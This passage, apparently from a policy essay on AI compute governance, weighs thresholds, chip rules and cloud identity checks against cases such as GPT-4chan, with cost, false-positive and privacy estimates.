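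One of the best-known careless projects was GPT-4chan. In 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on more than 130 million posts from an abusive section of the message board 4chan. He then used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages there, and published the weights on Hugging Face, which later blocked downloads. If the posts averaged 30 tokens, the training took about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about four days on one H100. None of the thresholds or chip rules described here would have applied. An identity check would have revealed little, since Kilcher presented the project in a video on his own channel.

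The state programme has far more computing power than the others, but it may not rent any of it. China can use its own chips, although it makes relatively few. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited estimates that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. American production was equivalent to about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips, so even 1% comes to 69,000. Each B300 does more than twice as much work as an H100, and a programme that could use all 69,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than a month. American chip rules can limit the size of that programme, but they can't require it to register its models in California.

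### Extending checks to every customer

Lawmakers could close one of the gaps in the table by making cloud companies verify the identity of everyone who rents an AI chip, at home or abroad. This rule would cover both the start-up and the criminal group.

Identity checks would make it easier to keep out people under sanctions and customers whom a provider had already banned. They would also give investigators a name to start from after a crime, and having to show a passport might deter some people from committing one. But a customer with no criminal record would pass, whatever they planned to train. Account checks can also fail against an organised group, as with the accounts that Anthropic says Chinese companies used to copy its models.

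Checking identity only above a minimum rental size would exempt most customers, but probably also the dangerous developers who use little compute. If checks began at one chip-month, or 720 chip-hours, the fine-tuning run on hacking texts would use only 4% of the minimum. A minimum low enough to cover that run would also cover many students and small firms.

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers who rent at least eight chips, and ten of them are hostile. A warning system that flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of everyone else, would flag about 1,009 customers, about 1,000 of them harmless. Fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would be right. These numbers are invented, and assuming 90% detection is generous for a company that can't see what its customers are training.

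Banks have had a similar problem for decades. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking trade group, published a survey of 19 banks that filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity in a year. At the typical bank, about 4% of the reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money worldwide. The banks had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful, and neither figure measures crimes the rules deterred. Even so, cloud checks would probably do worse at first, because a bank can see where the money goes.

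The cost would depend on how the company checked its customers. If verification cost $10 per customer, it would add almost a fifth to the price of the $53 fine-tuning job but a negligible amount to the nearly $390,000 a month that the start-up pays for 300 H100s. A large cloud company could spread the cost of the system over more customers than a small one could, so the checks could push business towards the largest providers.

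Universal checks would also create a register of everyone who rents AI chips. Criminals could steal it, and a government could use it to find journalists or researchers it disliked. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by having cloud companies keep the records themselves, delete them after a fixed period, and hand them over only with a court order. The government would then be less likely to spot a hostile customer in advance, but it could still trace one after an attack.

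None of this would affect developers who own their hardware. Governments could register larger privately owned clusters, as MIRI's draft treaty would for those with more than 16 H100s, but that would miss hobbyists and groups with a single server. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so many small groups will probably keep renting when they need that much computing power. For smaller models, such as the 8-billion-parameter model in the section on fine-tuning, they can use a gaming card they already own.
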